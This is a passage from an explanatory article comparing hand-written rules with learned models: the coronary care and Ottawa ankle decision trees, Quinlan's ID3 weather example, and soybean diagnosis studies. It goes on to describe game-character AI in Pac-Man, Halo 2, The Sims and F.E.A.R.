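Maintenance better explains why demand did not recover. Digital could justify a permanent staff because it processed many complicated orders and mistakes were expensive. A business with a smaller problem would have needed much the same interviews, testing and rewriting for a smaller return. Nobody seems to have measured how many projects ended for this reason, so this explanation remains a judgement based on a few well-documented cases.

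Part of the decline was also a change of name. Software companies kept selling inference engines under the name "business rules" systems, which let a bank or an insurer change its policies without rewriting its main programs. Most customers would not call these systems expert systems, or even AI. IBM bought a leading supplier, the French company ILOG, in 2009, and Apache KIE still develops open-source software of this kind.

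### Large rule bases in use today

People still write and maintain very large sets of rules. Snort and Suricata, which watch computer networks for signs of attack, can load tens of thousands of rules that describe suspicious traffic, and security specialists add more as new attacks appear. EasyList, which many ad blockers use, also contains tens of thousands of rules, and volunteers update it constantly because websites keep changing how they show advertisements. In both cases, a missing rule usually lets through one attack or advertisement, but the rest of the system still works.

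Hospitals use written rules too. MYCIN grew out of work on MEDIPHOR, a Stanford system that warned doctors when two drugs might interact. MYCIN's creators at first planned a similar program to flag unsuitable antibiotic prescriptions. They instead built a program for doctors to consult, because judging prescriptions would require an expert's knowledge and because a consulting program would not need connections to three separate hospital computers. Modern prescribing software is connected to patients' records and routinely checks new prescriptions against lists of interactions that specialists keep up to date.

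## Decision trees drawn by people and decision trees learned from data

A decision tree begins with a single question, called the root. Each answer is a branch that leads to another question or to a decision, called a leaf. A person or program using the tree starts at the root and follows the branch that matches each answer until reaching a leaf.

Hospitals use both trees that doctors have drawn by hand and trees that an algorithm has grown from patients' records.

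### Three questions about chest pain

A doctor treating a patient with chest pain may have to choose quickly between a scarce bed in the coronary care unit and an ordinary bed with a heart monitor. Green and Mehr (1997), in *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, studied this choice at a 100-bed rural hospital. In 1984 and 1985 its doctors sent 97 of 108 patients with suspected heart disease to the unit, although only 24 of the 108 had had a heart attack. Wegwarth, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Smart strategies for doctors and doctors-in-training*, attribute this to defensive medicine, since patients can sue a doctor for doing too little but rarely for doing too much.

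Green and Mehr described a simple rule for the decision in one sentence. Wegwarth and colleagues present it as a tree with three questions:

1. Does the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, show a change in the section called the ST segment? If so, the patient goes to the coronary care unit.
2. If not, is chest pain the patient's main complaint? If it isn't, the patient goes to an ordinary bed.
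3. If it is, does the patient have any other risk factor on a short list, such as an earlier heart attack? If so, the patient goes to the coronary care unit, and otherwise to an ordinary bed.

Suppose a man comes in because of chest pain. His ECG is normal, but he had a heart attack five years ago. The answers to the tree's three questions are no, yes and yes, so he goes to the coronary care unit. A woman with an ST segment change would go there after the first question, whether or not she had chest pain. Psychologists call this kind of tree fast-and-frugal because at least one answer to every question leads straight to a decision.

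The rule came out of a failed experiment. In November 1987 Green told the hospital's family doctors about the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, a formula that uses seven yes-or-no findings to estimate the probability that a patient's heart muscle is short of blood. In alternate weeks for a year from July 1988, the junior doctors had cards showing these probabilities. The cards made no measurable difference. The doctors sent 17 of 30 patients (57%) to the unit in weeks with the cards and 31 of 59 (53%) in weeks without them. But both figures were far below the earlier 90%, and the rate had already dropped to 56% in the six months before the doctors got the cards.

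Green and Mehr suspected that the doctors had simply learned which findings to look at. In interviews, the doctors could remember the seven factors but not the probabilities. To test whether knowing the factors could be enough, the researchers applied two simple rules to the hospital's cases. One was the rule with three questions, and the other sent a patient to the unit if more than two of the seven factors were present. Both rules separated patients who had heart attacks from those who did not about as well as the formula and the doctors did.

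Wegwarth and colleagues later described the tree as more accurate than the formula. Raab and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The power of simplicity*, write that the researchers introduced it at the hospital and that doctors still use it. The 1997 paper does not show that the tree was more accurate, and the study did not test it on the ward. The doctors in the trial used probability cards, and the researchers worked out afterwards how the tree would have done. The hospital's records for all four periods of the study included only 59 heart attacks, so a few patients could noticeably change any rule's score.

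The reason the doctors improved is also uncertain. *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units* (Hagen, 1997) partly credits months of informal feedback from the researchers. Green and Mehr considered their own explanation the most likely, but could not rule out that doctors became more selective because they expected colleagues to review their decisions.

### How much of the tree came from data?

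The formula's developers had examined 57 variables and kept the seven that best predicted heart trouble, so the tree's questions came partly from data. But Green and Mehr report no calculation behind the order of the questions or the decisions at the ends of the branches, and the tree doesn't use the formula's weights.

As a result, the tree and the formula can rank patients' risk differently. The probability cards give a 17% chance of heart trouble to a patient whose ST segment is raised or lowered but who has no chest pain and no relevant history. The tree sends this patient to the coronary care unit. Another patient has some chest pain, though it isn't the main complaint, as well as an earlier heart attack, a history of taking nitroglycerin for chest pain and an abnormal T wave, a different part of the ECG. The cards put this patient's chance at 47%, but the tree assigns the patient to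 an ordinary bed.

The tree could still match the formula overall if few patients were like these two. The researchers also scored both methods on how well they predicted heart attacks, although the formula predicts a wider range of heart trouble, including unstable angina.

The formula passes the rough test for machine learning, because recalculating it with data from different patients would change its weights. The tree is hand-authored, because it would stay the same until somebody redrew it, even though it uses the results of a statistical analysis.

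### Growing a tree from 14 Saturday mornings

*Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) describes ID3, a program that builds a decision tree from examples. Quinlan hoped such programs would ease the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Interviewing an expert typically produced a few rules a day, and a complicated expert system might need thousands.

Quinlan explains the method with 14 invented Saturday mornings. Each is positive if it suits some unspecified activity and negative if it doesn't.

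| Morning | Outlook | Temperature | Humidity | Windy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sunny | hot | high | no | negative |
| 2 | sunny | hot | high | yes | negative |
| 3 | overcast | hot | high | no | positive |
| 4 | rain | mild | high | no | positive |
| 5 | rain | cool | normal | no | positive |
| 6 | rain | cool | normal | yes | negative |
| 7 | overcast | cool | normal | yes | positive |
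| 8 | sunny | mild | high | no | negative |
| 9 | sunny | cool | normal | no | positive |
| 10 | rain | mild | normal | no | positive |
| 11 | sunny | mild | normal | yes | positive |
| 12 | overcast | mild | high | yes | positive |
| 13 | overcast | hot | normal | no | positive |
| 14 | rain | mild | high | yes | negative |

ID3 looks for the question that removes the most uncertainty about the label. It measures uncertainty by entropy, in units called bits. For a group with p positive and n negative examples, the formula is:

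entropy = −(p/(p + n)) log₂(p/(p + n)) − (n/(p + n)) log₂(n/(p + n))

The entropy is 0 if every example in the group has the same label, and 1 bit if the group is evenly divided. With 9 positive and 5 negative mornings, it is

−(9/14) log₂(9/14) − (5/14) log₂(5/14) = 0.4098 + 0.5305 ≈ 0.940 bits

The program then tries each possible question in turn. Asking about the outlook divides the mornings into three groups.

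| Outlook | Positive | Negative | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 2 | 3 | 0.971 |
| Overcast | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 3 | 2 | 0.971 |

To find the uncertainty that would remain after this question, ID3 averages the three entropies, weighting each by the group's share of the mornings:

(5/14 × 0.971) + (4/14 × 0) + (5/14 × 0.971) = 0.694 bits

The reduction in entropy is the question's information gain. For outlook it is 0.940 − 0.694 = 0.246 bits. The same calculation gives 0.151 for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature. Outlook has the largest gain, mostly because all four overcast mornings are positive, so it becomes the root of the tree.

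ID3 now repeats the procedure within each group. The overcast mornings need no further question. Among the five sunny mornings, humidity separates the labels perfectly, since the three humid ones are negative and the other two are positive. Wind does the same for the rainy mornings, with two windy ones negative and three calm ones positive. The finished tree is:

- If the outlook is overcast, the morning is positive.
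- If it is sunny, the morning is positive with normal humidity and negative with high humidity.
- If it is raining, the morning is positive without wind and negative with it.

The tree classifies all 14 mornings correctly without testing temperature. It can also classify mornings that aren't in the table. For example, it classifies an overcast, cool, calm morning with normal humidity as positive after a single test.

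Many other trees would fit the same 14 mornings. Quinlan prefers simple ones because they are more likely to reflect a real pattern than coincidences in the examples. ID3 usually finds a fairly simple tree, but it can miss a better one because it chooses each question without looking ahead to later ones.

For large collections, ID3 started with a random selection of examples and grew a tree that classified them correctly. It tested the tree on the remaining examples, added some of the misclassified ones to the selection, and grew a new tree. After a few rounds, this produced correct trees for collections of up to 30,000 examples.

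### Two trees that run in the same way

A computer could use the same short program to follow the coronary care tree and the weather tree. Both trees contain choices made by people and information from data, but in different places.

| | Coronary care tree | Weather tree |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the possible questions | Statistical analysis of 57 variables | Quinlan's choice of four weather attributes |
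| What set the order of the questions | Green and Mehr's judgement | ID3's calculation |
| What set the decisions at the leaves | Green and Mehr's judgement | The labels of the 14 mornings |
| How to get a different tree | Redraw it | Run ID3 on different examples |

A small change to the weather examples can change the learned tree. If the two humid overcast mornings, numbers 3 and 12, had been negative, there would be seven positive and seven negative mornings, with an entropy of 1 bit. The gain for outlook would fall to 0.021 bits and the gain for humidity would rise to 0.408, so ID3 would test humidity first, without anyone having to edit ID3 or the tree.

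A person could have drawn the original weather tree from years of experience with Saturday morning weather. The tree would have the same questions and leaves, but it would be hand-authored, like Graham's early spam rules.

Experts can also influence a learned tree by preparing the examples, though the algorithm still chooses the questions. Quinlan notes that some users of these programs trained them on a small set of cases from an expert, who had left out repetition and made sure to include rare situations.

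### The Ottawa ankle rules

The Ottawa ankle rules, which help doctors decide whether an injured ankle needs an X-ray, are harder to classify. Most injured ankles aren't broken, but emergency departments used to X-ray nearly all of them. Ian Stiell, an emergency physician in Ottawa, and his colleagues published the first version in 1992, after recording 32 findings in each of 750 adult patients.

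The researchers checked whether two doctors who examined the same patient agreed on each finding, since a rule would be of little use if its answer depended on which doctor applied it. They then looked for combinations of findings that would identify every fracture. One method was recursive partitioning, which repeatedly divides the patients into groups by whichever finding best separates broken ankles from the others. ID3 builds its trees in much the same way.

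The first ankle rule included a question about whether the patient was 55 or older. Stiell's group then studied more than 1,000 further patients, repeated the analysis and dropped the question about age. Under the revised rule, a patient with pain near the ankle bones needs an X-ray if either of two things is true:

- Pressing on certain parts of either ankle bone hurts.
- The patient could not take four steps straight after the injury and still can't in the emergency department.

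By the rough test, the rules are at least partly learned, because calculations on patients' records helped select the questions and different patients could have led to different ones. But people had a larger role than in the weather tree. They chose the 32 findings, judged which were reliable and worded the final rule so that doctors could remember it. They also decided that missing a fracture was much worse than taking an unnecessary X-ray, a judgment they could not have calculated from the ankle data.

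Bachmann and colleagues (2003) later reviewed 27 studies of the rules in *Accuracy of Ottawa Ankle Rules to Exclude Fractures of the Ankle and Mid-foot* and found that fewer than 2% of the patients who tested negative under the rules had a fracture.

Other medical trees are closer to the weather tree. Goldman, Weinberg and colleagues (1982), in *A Computer-Derived Protocol to Aid in the Diagnosis of Emergency Room Patients*, used recursive partitioning on data from 482 patients to make a flow chart with nine clinical factors, then tested it on 468 other patients. An algorithm selected the chart's questions, though it looks like something a committee of doctors might draw.

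In *Translating predictive models into clinical practice* (2026), researchers used routine hospital data to train several decision trees to predict delirium after surgery. When trees performed about equally well, the researchers made the final selection, choosing one with fewer questions because it would be easier to use.

A good tree may still have no effect on what doctors do. Hagen recounts that researchers tested a later chest-pain protocol by Goldman's group and found no significant change in admissions. But according to *Decision rule improves cardiac triage*, after one emergency department introduced a different chest-pain rule, doctors sent 36% of patients without major complications to less intensive care, up from 21%. They sent 33 of the 35 patients with major complications to closely monitored beds, compared with 8 of 9 before. Those numbers are too small to show whether the rule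 affected safety.

### An expert's rules against learned rules

Few researchers have tested hand-written and learned rules on the same cases. Michalski and Chilausky (1980) made the best-known early comparison in *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples*. They built two sets of rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases. They wrote one set from a plant pathologist's descriptions of how to recognise each disease, and a program called AQ11 derived the other from 290 diagnosed plants. AQ11 produced "if-then" rules rather than a tree, but people building decision trees face the same choice between obtaining knowledge from an expert and obtaining it from examples.

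The researchers tested both sets of rules on 340 other plants. The learned rules ranked the correct disease first in 97.6% of cases, compared with 71.8% for the expert's rules. Both sets could suggest more than one disease. The learned rules' suggestions included the correct disease every time, and the expert's did about 97% of the time.

The expert's rules therefore rarely missed the right disease altogether. Their main weakness was in ranking the possibilities, and the ranking depended on numbers that the researchers had chosen. Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, explain how this worked in a later version of the system. They split the expert's description of a disease into important signs, which made up 80% of the score, and confirming signs, which made up 20%. In one example, a plant met six of the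 seven important conditions for downy mildew and one of the two confirming ones:

0.8 × 6/7 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.79

The researchers had assumed the 80% and 20% weights. Different weights might have ranked more of the correct diseases first, so the experiment tested both the expert's knowledge and this way of scoring.

The published expert rules may also have contained mistakes. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) reports an analysis by Marion Edwards, who had tried to repeat part of the study. One expert rule required below-normal rainfall for a root disease, but all ten test plants with that disease came from places with above-normal rainfall. For a leaf disease, the expert rule required normal or higher rainfall, while the learned rule required normal or lower. Only 20 of the 340 test plants had either disease, so correcting the two rules would probably have closed only a small part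 of the gap.

Edwards could not reproduce the published results for the expert's rules, even for a simple rule. This isn't strong evidence against the experiment, because the public data she used differed from the original. In 144 cases, the data described a plant's stem as both normal and lodged (bent over). She concluded that somebody had probably swapped "yes" and "no" for lodging. Correcting the data made little difference to her overall results.

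The learned rules also depended on human expertise. Plant pathologists had supplied the diagnoses in the training examples, and people had chosen which features of the plants to record. The experiment suggests that these pathologists, much like the experts McDermott interviewed at Digital, were better at doing their work than at explaining how they did it.

A later comparison produced a much closer result. *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models versus "Hand Crafted" Expert Systems* (Ben-David and Frank, 2009) compared a credit-scoring expert system used in business with dozens of learned models. None of the models was significantly more accurate than the expert system at placing applicants in categories. Some were significantly better at predicting the rating as a number, but most were not.

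Ben-David and Frank also argued that researchers mostly publish the cases in which learning wins, which would make the soybean result look more typical than it is. Their study covered only one expert system, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two methods are equally good. Still, it is a fairer test of what hand-written rules can do, because the system was a finished product that a business relied on, while the soybean rules were part of an experiment.

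### When a hand-drawn tree is the better choice

An algorithm needs enough examples to tell a real pattern from an accident. The cards for the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument list 54 probabilities, one for each combination of findings. Green and Mehr had records for 292 patients, an average of between five and six per combination, with about one heart attack among them. That was too few to estimate 54 separate probabilities. The instrument's formula needed data on several thousand patients from elsewhere, and it still had to assume that each finding contributes to the risk in a regular way.

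Woike, Hoffrage and Martignon (2017) explain in *Integrating and Testing Natural Frequencies, Naïve Bayes, and Fast-and-Frugal Trees* that large trees run into the same difficulty. Each new question divides the cases again, until a leaf may contain only one or two. On 11 medical data sets, short fast-and-frugal trees generally predicted new cases better than a method that looked up every past patient with exactly the same findings.

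Wegwarth and colleagues report similar results from medicine, sport and economics. When there was little data to learn from, fast-and-frugal trees predicted as well as logistic regression, the statistical method behind the heart formula. They came within one percentage point of CART, a standard algorithm for growing larger trees. *Models for diagnosing chest pain* (1997) describes CART's overall performance on patients with chest pain as "rather disappointing", though it was useful for identifying important signs.

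In the comparisons by Woike and colleagues, simple procedures built the short trees from data, so the trees' success supports keeping trees small. It doesn't show that a person would have picked equally good questions, though people sometimes cite these results in favour of human judgement.

With no relevant data, people have to draw the tree themselves. *Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction* (Martignon, Erickson and Viale, 2022) gives an example from the Covid pandemic, when doctors in the German city of Tübingen had to decide quickly which patients needed a hospital bed. Statements from several of them led to a tree that combined three features, including low blood pressure and an oxygen saturation below 90%. The doctors had judged these signs from shared experience. Because a group of doctors can agree on a bad question, a hospital that adopted such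 a tree would want to check it against patients' outcomes as soon as it had enough data.

People may draw a tree by hand even when data exists because they need to agree on it. If several departments have to follow the same procedure, their staff can argue about each question before they adopt it. A nurse who objects to a limit can say so, and the group can change only that limit. Retraining an algorithm on new data might rearrange the whole tree, as relabelling two mornings did in the weather example. People can discuss a learned tree too, but it becomes partly hand-authored once they change its questions to reach a compromise.

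Some decisions also have criteria that data can't improve. Suppose a law grants a heating allowance to everyone over 65 with an income below £12,000. An official can turn this into a tree with two questions, one about age and one about income. A program that learned from past decisions might produce the same tree, but if officials had often wrongly refused people with savings, its tree might also include a question about savings. If parliament raised the income limit to £13,000, the official could update the tree the same day, while the program would have no decisions under the new law to learn from.

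## How scripted game characters decide what to do

A game character, also called a non-player character, is a figure in a video game that the program, rather than the player, controls. It usually follows a structure that somebody wrote in advance. The program has to go through that structure repeatedly, often dozens of times a second, because the player keeps changing the situation.

### The four ghosts in *Pac-Man*

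In *Pac-Man*, an arcade game that Namco released in 1980, the player steers Pac-Man through a maze, eating dots while four ghosts chase him. The game's designer, Toru Iwatani, said in an interview that MAMEWorld (1986) reproduces that he wanted each ghost to move differently, because four enemies following Pac-Man in single file would have been "tiresome and flat".

*The Pac-Man Dossier* (Pittman, 2015) sets out the ghosts' rules, which Pittman checked against the game's code. The program treats the screen as a grid of tiles and gives each ghost a target tile. All four ghosts steer towards their targets in the same way, so their different personalities come from the rules for choosing the targets.

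Suppose Pac-Man is at (14, 20) and facing left, with x increasing to the right and y increasing downward. Blinky, the red ghost, is at (18, 16), and Clyde, the orange one, is at (9, 26).

| Ghost | Rule for the target | Calculation | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinky | Pac-Man's own tile | none | (14, 20) |
| Pinky | Four tiles ahead of Pac-Man | (14 − 4, 20) | (10, 20) |
| Inky | As far beyond a point two tiles ahead of Pac-Man as Blinky is before it | (2 × 12 − 18, 2 × 20 − 16) | (6, 24) |
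| Clyde | Pac-Man's tile from eight or more tiles away, otherwise Clyde's home corner | √(5² + 6²) ≈ 7.8 | Bottom left corner |

Inky's rule is the most complicated. The point two tiles ahead of Pac-Man is (12, 20), which is six tiles left of Blinky and four tiles down. Inky's target is another six tiles left and four down, at (6, 24), so it gets closer to Pac-Man whenever Blinky does. Clyde is just inside the eight-tile limit, so it heads for its corner. If it were one tile further down, it would be 8.6 tiles away and would head straight for Pac-Man.

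As a ghost approaches a junction, the program measures the straight-line distance to the ghost's target from the first tile along each exit, and picks the exit with the shortest distance. Ghosts can't choose to turn back the way they came. Suppose Blinky is moving down and can continue down to (18, 18) or turn right to (19, 17). Those tiles are about 4.5 and 5.8 tiles from Pac-Man, so Blinky continues down. If two exits tie, the program picks whichever comes first in the order up, left, down, right. It doesn't plan a route to the target and ignores any walls further along, so a ghost sometimes takes the longer way round.

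In Pac-Man, a timer switches the ghosts between chasing and scattering. When they scatter, each ghost heads for a fixed target outside the maze near its own corner. It can never reach the target, so it circles nearby. On the first level the ghosts scatter four times, for 7, 7, 5 and 5 seconds, with 20 seconds of chasing between scatters. After that they chase for the rest of the level, unless the player loses a life, which restarts the timer. On the second level the third chase lasts more than 17 minutes, so the player in effect gets only three breaks. Toru Iwatani, the game's designer, introduced these waves because he thought a person under constant attack "becomes discouraged".

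The code also contains an overflow error, in which one calculation spills into another. When Pac-Man faces up, the point ahead of him should be directly above him, but the error also moves it left by the same number of tiles. With the same coordinates, and ignoring the maze's walls, Pinky's target should be (14, 16) but comes out as (10, 16), and Inky's should be (10, 20) but comes out as (6, 20). Both ghosts therefore aim four tiles too far left. Namco shipped the game with this error, and players who know about it can allow for it.

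By Pittman's account, the other two ghosts, Inky and Clyde, don't move at random during a chase, although their rules are hard enough to follow that their movement can look random. Iwatani recalled that these two "move more at random". Ghosts use random numbers to choose their turns only after Pac-Man eats one of the large dots that let him eat them, and the program restarts the sequence of numbers from the same point at each new level or lost life. A player who repeats the same moves with the same timing therefore meets the same ghosts in the same places. Many players memorised whole routes, and the ghosts never adapt to them.

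### A guard as a finite state machine

Chasing, scattering and running away frightened are three states, and the game has fixed conditions for moving between them. This makes the controller a finite state machine, which is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state when specified conditions are met.

An invented guard in a castle could have four states.

| Current state | Next state | Condition |
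|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Chase | The guard sees the player |
| Chase | Attack | The player is within two metres |
| Attack | Chase | The player is no longer within two metres |
| Chase | Patrol | The guard loses sight of the player |
| Patrol, chase or attack | Flee | The guard's health falls below 25% |
| Flee | Patrol | The guard's health recovers to 25% |

The table contains eight transitions, since three states lead to fleeing. This design is easy to draw, explain and program, and it works well for a guard this simple.

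The state machine becomes harder to manage as the guard gets more abilities. If a developer wants the guard to search the place where it last saw the player, the transition from chase to patrol has to lead to a new search state instead. The search state also needs three new transitions: to chase if the guard finds the player, to patrol if it gives up, and to flee if somebody hurts it.

With n states, there are n(n − 1) possible transitions, because each state could lead to every other. Four states allow 12, five allow 20 and ten allow 90. A developer will leave many of these out, but still has to decide which. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) points out that adding a state means reconsidering the existing transitions as well as writing new ones. Two conditions can also become true at the same moment. A guard might lose sight of the player just as its health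 drops below 25%, and the table doesn't specify whether it should then patrol or flee.

Developers can reduce the work by grouping states into a hierarchical finite state machine. If patrol, chase, attack and search all belong to a larger state called "on duty", a single transition from that state to "flee" covers all four. Developers still have to choose the groups, and the states within each group may still need many transitions between them.

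### The same guard as a behaviour tree

Game developers created behaviour trees to make characters easier to extend. A behaviour tree is a hierarchy of conditions and actions that the program checks in a fixed order to select what a character does. At regular intervals, the program sends a signal called a tick down from the root. Each part of the tree that receives the tick returns success, failure or, if an action is still under way, running.

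Two kinds of node do most of the work of choosing:

- A sequence tries its parts in order and stops at the first one that fails or is still running. It succeeds only if all of them succeed.
- A fallback tries its parts in order and stops at the first one that succeeds or is still running. It fails only if all of them fail.

The original four-state guard can be a fallback with four branches, the first three of which are sequences:

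1. Is the guard's health below 25%? Flee.
2. Is the player in sight? Is the player within two metres? Attack.
3. Is the player in sight? Chase.
4. Patrol.

Suppose a guard in good health sees the player ten metres away. Just after the first tick, the player shoots the guard with an arrow, reducing its health to 20%.

| Part of the tree | First tick | Second tick |
|---|---|---|
| Is health below 25%? | Failure | Success |
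| Flee | Not reached | Running |
| Is the player in sight? | Success | Not reached |
| Is the player within two metres? | Failure | Not reached |
| Attack | Not reached | Not reached |
| Is the player in sight? | Success | Not reached |
| Chase | Running | Not reached |
| Patrol | Not reached | Not reached |

On the first tick, the first two sequences fail, so the fallback runs the third, which makes the guard chase the player. On the second tick, the first sequence makes the guard run away, and the fallback stops there. The chase no longer receives a tick, so it ends. Nobody had to write a transition from chasing to fleeing, because the order of the branches gives fleeing priority over everything else.

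To add searching, the developer inserts a branch between chasing and patrolling that sends the guard to search where it last saw the player, if it remembers the place. The other branches stay the same. If the new branch came after patrolling, the guard would never search, because patrolling is always possible and the fallback would stop there.

Colledanchise and Ögren compare a transition in a state machine to the "goto" instruction in early programming languages, which jumps to another part of a program and doesn't come back. In a behaviour tree, control returns to the parent node, which determines what happens next. The "chase" behaviour therefore doesn't need to include anything about fleeing or patrolling, and a developer can reuse it in another character's tree.

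Either design can produce any behaviour the other can, so the choice depends mainly on which is easier to write and change. State machines are sometimes better. With the rules above, a guard whose health hovers around 25% will keep turning round, a fault that game developers call dithering. In the state machine, the developer can fix this by changing one number, so that a fleeing guard returns only when its health reaches 50%. The behaviour tree has no "flee" state to record that the guard is already running away, so the developer has to store that fact separately and add a condition to check it. Behaviour trees can also waste time rechecking conditions that rarely change.

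A behaviour tree can do more than an ordinary decision tree. Colledanchise and Ögren show how to turn any decision tree into a behaviour tree. For example, the rule "If the door is open, walk through it, otherwise wait" becomes a fallback with two branches. The first is a sequence of checking whether the door is open and then walking through it, and the second is waiting.

The conversion works only if the actions always report that they are running. If the door is open but a table blocks the way, "walk through it" might report failure. The fallback would then make the character wait, although the decision tree prescribes waiting only when the door is closed. A decision tree cannot respond to an action's failure, but developers often want a behaviour tree to try another action when one fails. In another of the book's examples, a robot tries the front door of a building and goes to the back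 door if that fails.

The guard's tree is hand-authored, but a learning program can also build behaviour trees, as it can decision trees. Colledanchise and Ögren devote a chapter to such methods.

### Designing the enemies in *Halo 2*

*Halo 2*, a science fiction shooting game that Bungie released in 2004, helped make behaviour trees popular. In the conference paper *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI*, the game's AI programmer, Isla (2005), describes a structure with about 50 behaviours at its core. He calls it both a hierarchical finite state machine and a behaviour tree, though it isn't strictly a tree because some behaviours appear in several places.

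Most choices in *Halo 2* work like the guard's fallback. The program goes down a list of behaviours in order of priority and picks the first that is possible. A higher-priority behaviour can interrupt it later. Isla thought this was close to how people usually solve problems, by trying the best option first and then the second best.

A fixed order causes trouble when priorities depend on the situation. A computer-controlled soldier should normally fight before getting into a nearby vehicle, but should get in first if the player is already inside. Isla's solution was to list the vehicle twice:

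1. If the player is in a vehicle, get into it.
2. Fight.
3. Get into a nearby vehicle.

The first entry is what Isla calls an impulse, a condition that points to a behaviour defined elsewhere. Impulses also gave characters their personalities. Grunts, the cowardly aliens, had unusually many impulses to retreat, while human marines had extra behaviours for working together.

Some impulses existed only briefly. When a leader died, the program added "flee because the leader died" to the lists of nearby followers for a second or two. Adding the impulse to the list, rather than making followers run immediately, let the program check everything with a higher priority first. This kept a follower from abandoning something more important, such as getting into the player's vehicle.

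The characters also acted on what they had seen, which could be out of date. The program kept a separate record of where each character had last seen its targets, so a player who slipped behind a wall could leave an enemy attacking the wrong place. A simpler program could have given every enemy the player's exact position at all times, but then players could not have tricked them.

Level designers needed to control the characters' behaviour without programming it. They could give a group of characters an order, which set the area to occupy and a style, meaning a list of behaviours to allow or forbid. A defensive style ruled out charging and searching, and an aggressive one ruled out self-preservation. By changing the style, designers could make the same enemies cautious in one scene and reckless in the next.

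Adjusting the characters' numbers was another large job. Isla calculated that three parameters for each of about 115 behaviours, in about 30 types of character, would come to about 10,350 numbers for people to choose and maintain. Bungie avoided most of this work by letting one character inherit its numbers from another. A white elite, for example, was a tougher and more aggressive version of a red elite, so its file listed only the numbers that differed.

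### Scoring the choices in *The Sims*

Another method is to give every option a score, often called a utility score, and choose among the highest-scoring ones. *The Sims*, Maxis's 2000 game about the daily lives of simulated people, works this way. Eight measures determine most of what a Sim does: hunger, comfort, hygiene, bladder, energy, fun, social and room (Grand Text Auto, 2008). Objects in the house "advertise" how much they would improve these measures. A refrigerator, for example, advertises that it can reduce hunger.

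Doornbos (1997), in *"Find Best Action" Primitive*, a design document written at Maxis during development, gives an early version of the calculation. The program works out the Sim's happiness now, then again with the advertised improvement added. The difference is the option's basic score. Each measure has a cutoff above which further improvement counts for nothing, so a Sim who has eaten enough gains nothing from more food. The program then reduces the score for objects that are further away:

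final score = basic score / (attenuation × distance + 1)

Attenuation is a number that sets how much distance matters. Designers could choose a different value for each activity, and a value of 0 would make distance irrelevant.

In an invented example with only two measures, a Sim has 30 points for food and 60 for fun. Happiness is the average of the two, 45. The cutoffs are 80 for food and 70 for fun, and the attenuation is 0.2. The refrigerator offers 40 points of food, which would raise happiness to (70 + 60) / 2 = 65. The television offers 40 points of fun, but only the first 10 count, so happiness would rise to (30 + 70) / 2 = 50.

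| Object | Basic score | Distance in tiles | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 20 | 10 | 20 / 3 = 6.7 |
| Television | 5 | 1 | 5 / 1.2 = 4.2 |

The Sim goes to the refrigerator. If the player placed the refrigerator 20 tiles away, its score would fall to 20 / 5 = 4.0, and the Sim would watch television instead. The designers wrote the advertisements, cutoffs and formula, but no rule for choosing between food and television. The choice depends on those numbers, the Sim's condition and the layout of the house.

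Sims in the 1997 version always chose the option with the highest score, which made the game worse. In PC Gamer's *Will Wright says the original Sims AI was actually too good*, the lead designer recalls that in early versions almost anything the player did was worse than leaving the Sims alone. Maxis therefore made each Sim choose at random from its top few priorities. The hungry Sim in the example might now sit in front of the television, giving the player a reason to step in.

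Isla had considered scores for *Halo 2* and decided that they would not work well for its larger decisions. A designer can adjust the scores of two or three options until the right one wins, but with twenty options, changing a score to fix one choice is likely to disrupt several others. Bungie needed exact priorities, such as having characters always follow the player into a vehicle. Such priorities were rarely necessary in *The Sims*, because a Sim who watches television before dinner is still behaving plausibly.

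### Planning in *F.E.A.R.*

Priority lists and scores both select one behaviour at a time. In *F.E.A.R.*, a shooting game that Monolith Productions released in 2005, the program can combine several actions into a plan. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006) explains that designers give each character a set of goals, such as killing an enemy or patrolling, and a set of actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must be true before the character can do it, and effects that it is expected to make true.

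A simplified soldier might have four actions, with costs invented for this example.

| Action | Precondition | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | The gun is loaded | The enemy is dead | 2 |
| Reload | The soldier has ammunition | The gun is loaded | 1 |
| Punch | The soldier is next to the enemy | The enemy is dead | 1 |
| Run to the enemy | There is a clear path | The soldier is next to the enemy | 6 |

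The soldier's goal is to kill an enemy, but its gun is empty. It could achieve the goal by shooting or punching. Shooting requires a loaded gun, so one possible plan is "reload, then shoot", with a total cost of 3. Punching requires the soldier to be next to the enemy, so another is "run to the enemy, then punch", with a total cost of 7. The program chooses the plan with the lower cost. If the soldier has no ammunition, only the second plan is possible. If something also blocks the path, neither plan is possible, and the program turns to a lower-priority goal.

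This resembles the way MYCIN turned the conditions of one rule into new goals, but the soldier's program searches for actions rather than a conclusion. *F.E.A.R.* finds the plan with the lowest total weight using A*, a standard search method that most games use to find walking routes. Here, A* searches through possible situations joined by actions instead of places joined by paths. The finished plan then controls a finite state machine with only three states, which move the character somewhere, play an animation or use an object.

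Orkin shows how goals can be separated from actions by giving a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The soldier walks around until it sees the player, then shoots. The assassin moves invisibly, clings to a wall and leaps down to attack with its fists. The rat can only patrol because it has no action for killing. Late in development, Monolith added a flying drone enemy by combining a ghost's actions for moving through the air with a soldier's actions for using weapons.

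In Monolith's earlier game *No One Lives Forever 2*, each goal contained its own state machine. When the designers decided late in development that characters should turn on the light in dark rooms, a programmer had to work out how to fit this into every goal's state machine. With a planner, Orkin writes, they could have added one action, "turn on the lights", and made light a precondition for walking somewhere.

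Planning also lets a character respond when an action fails. In one of Orkin's examples, a soldier tries to come through a door that the player is holding shut. The attempt fails, so the program makes a new plan and the soldier kicks the door. When that fails too, the soldier dives through a window and attacks the player at close range.

### How much of the behaviour did people write?

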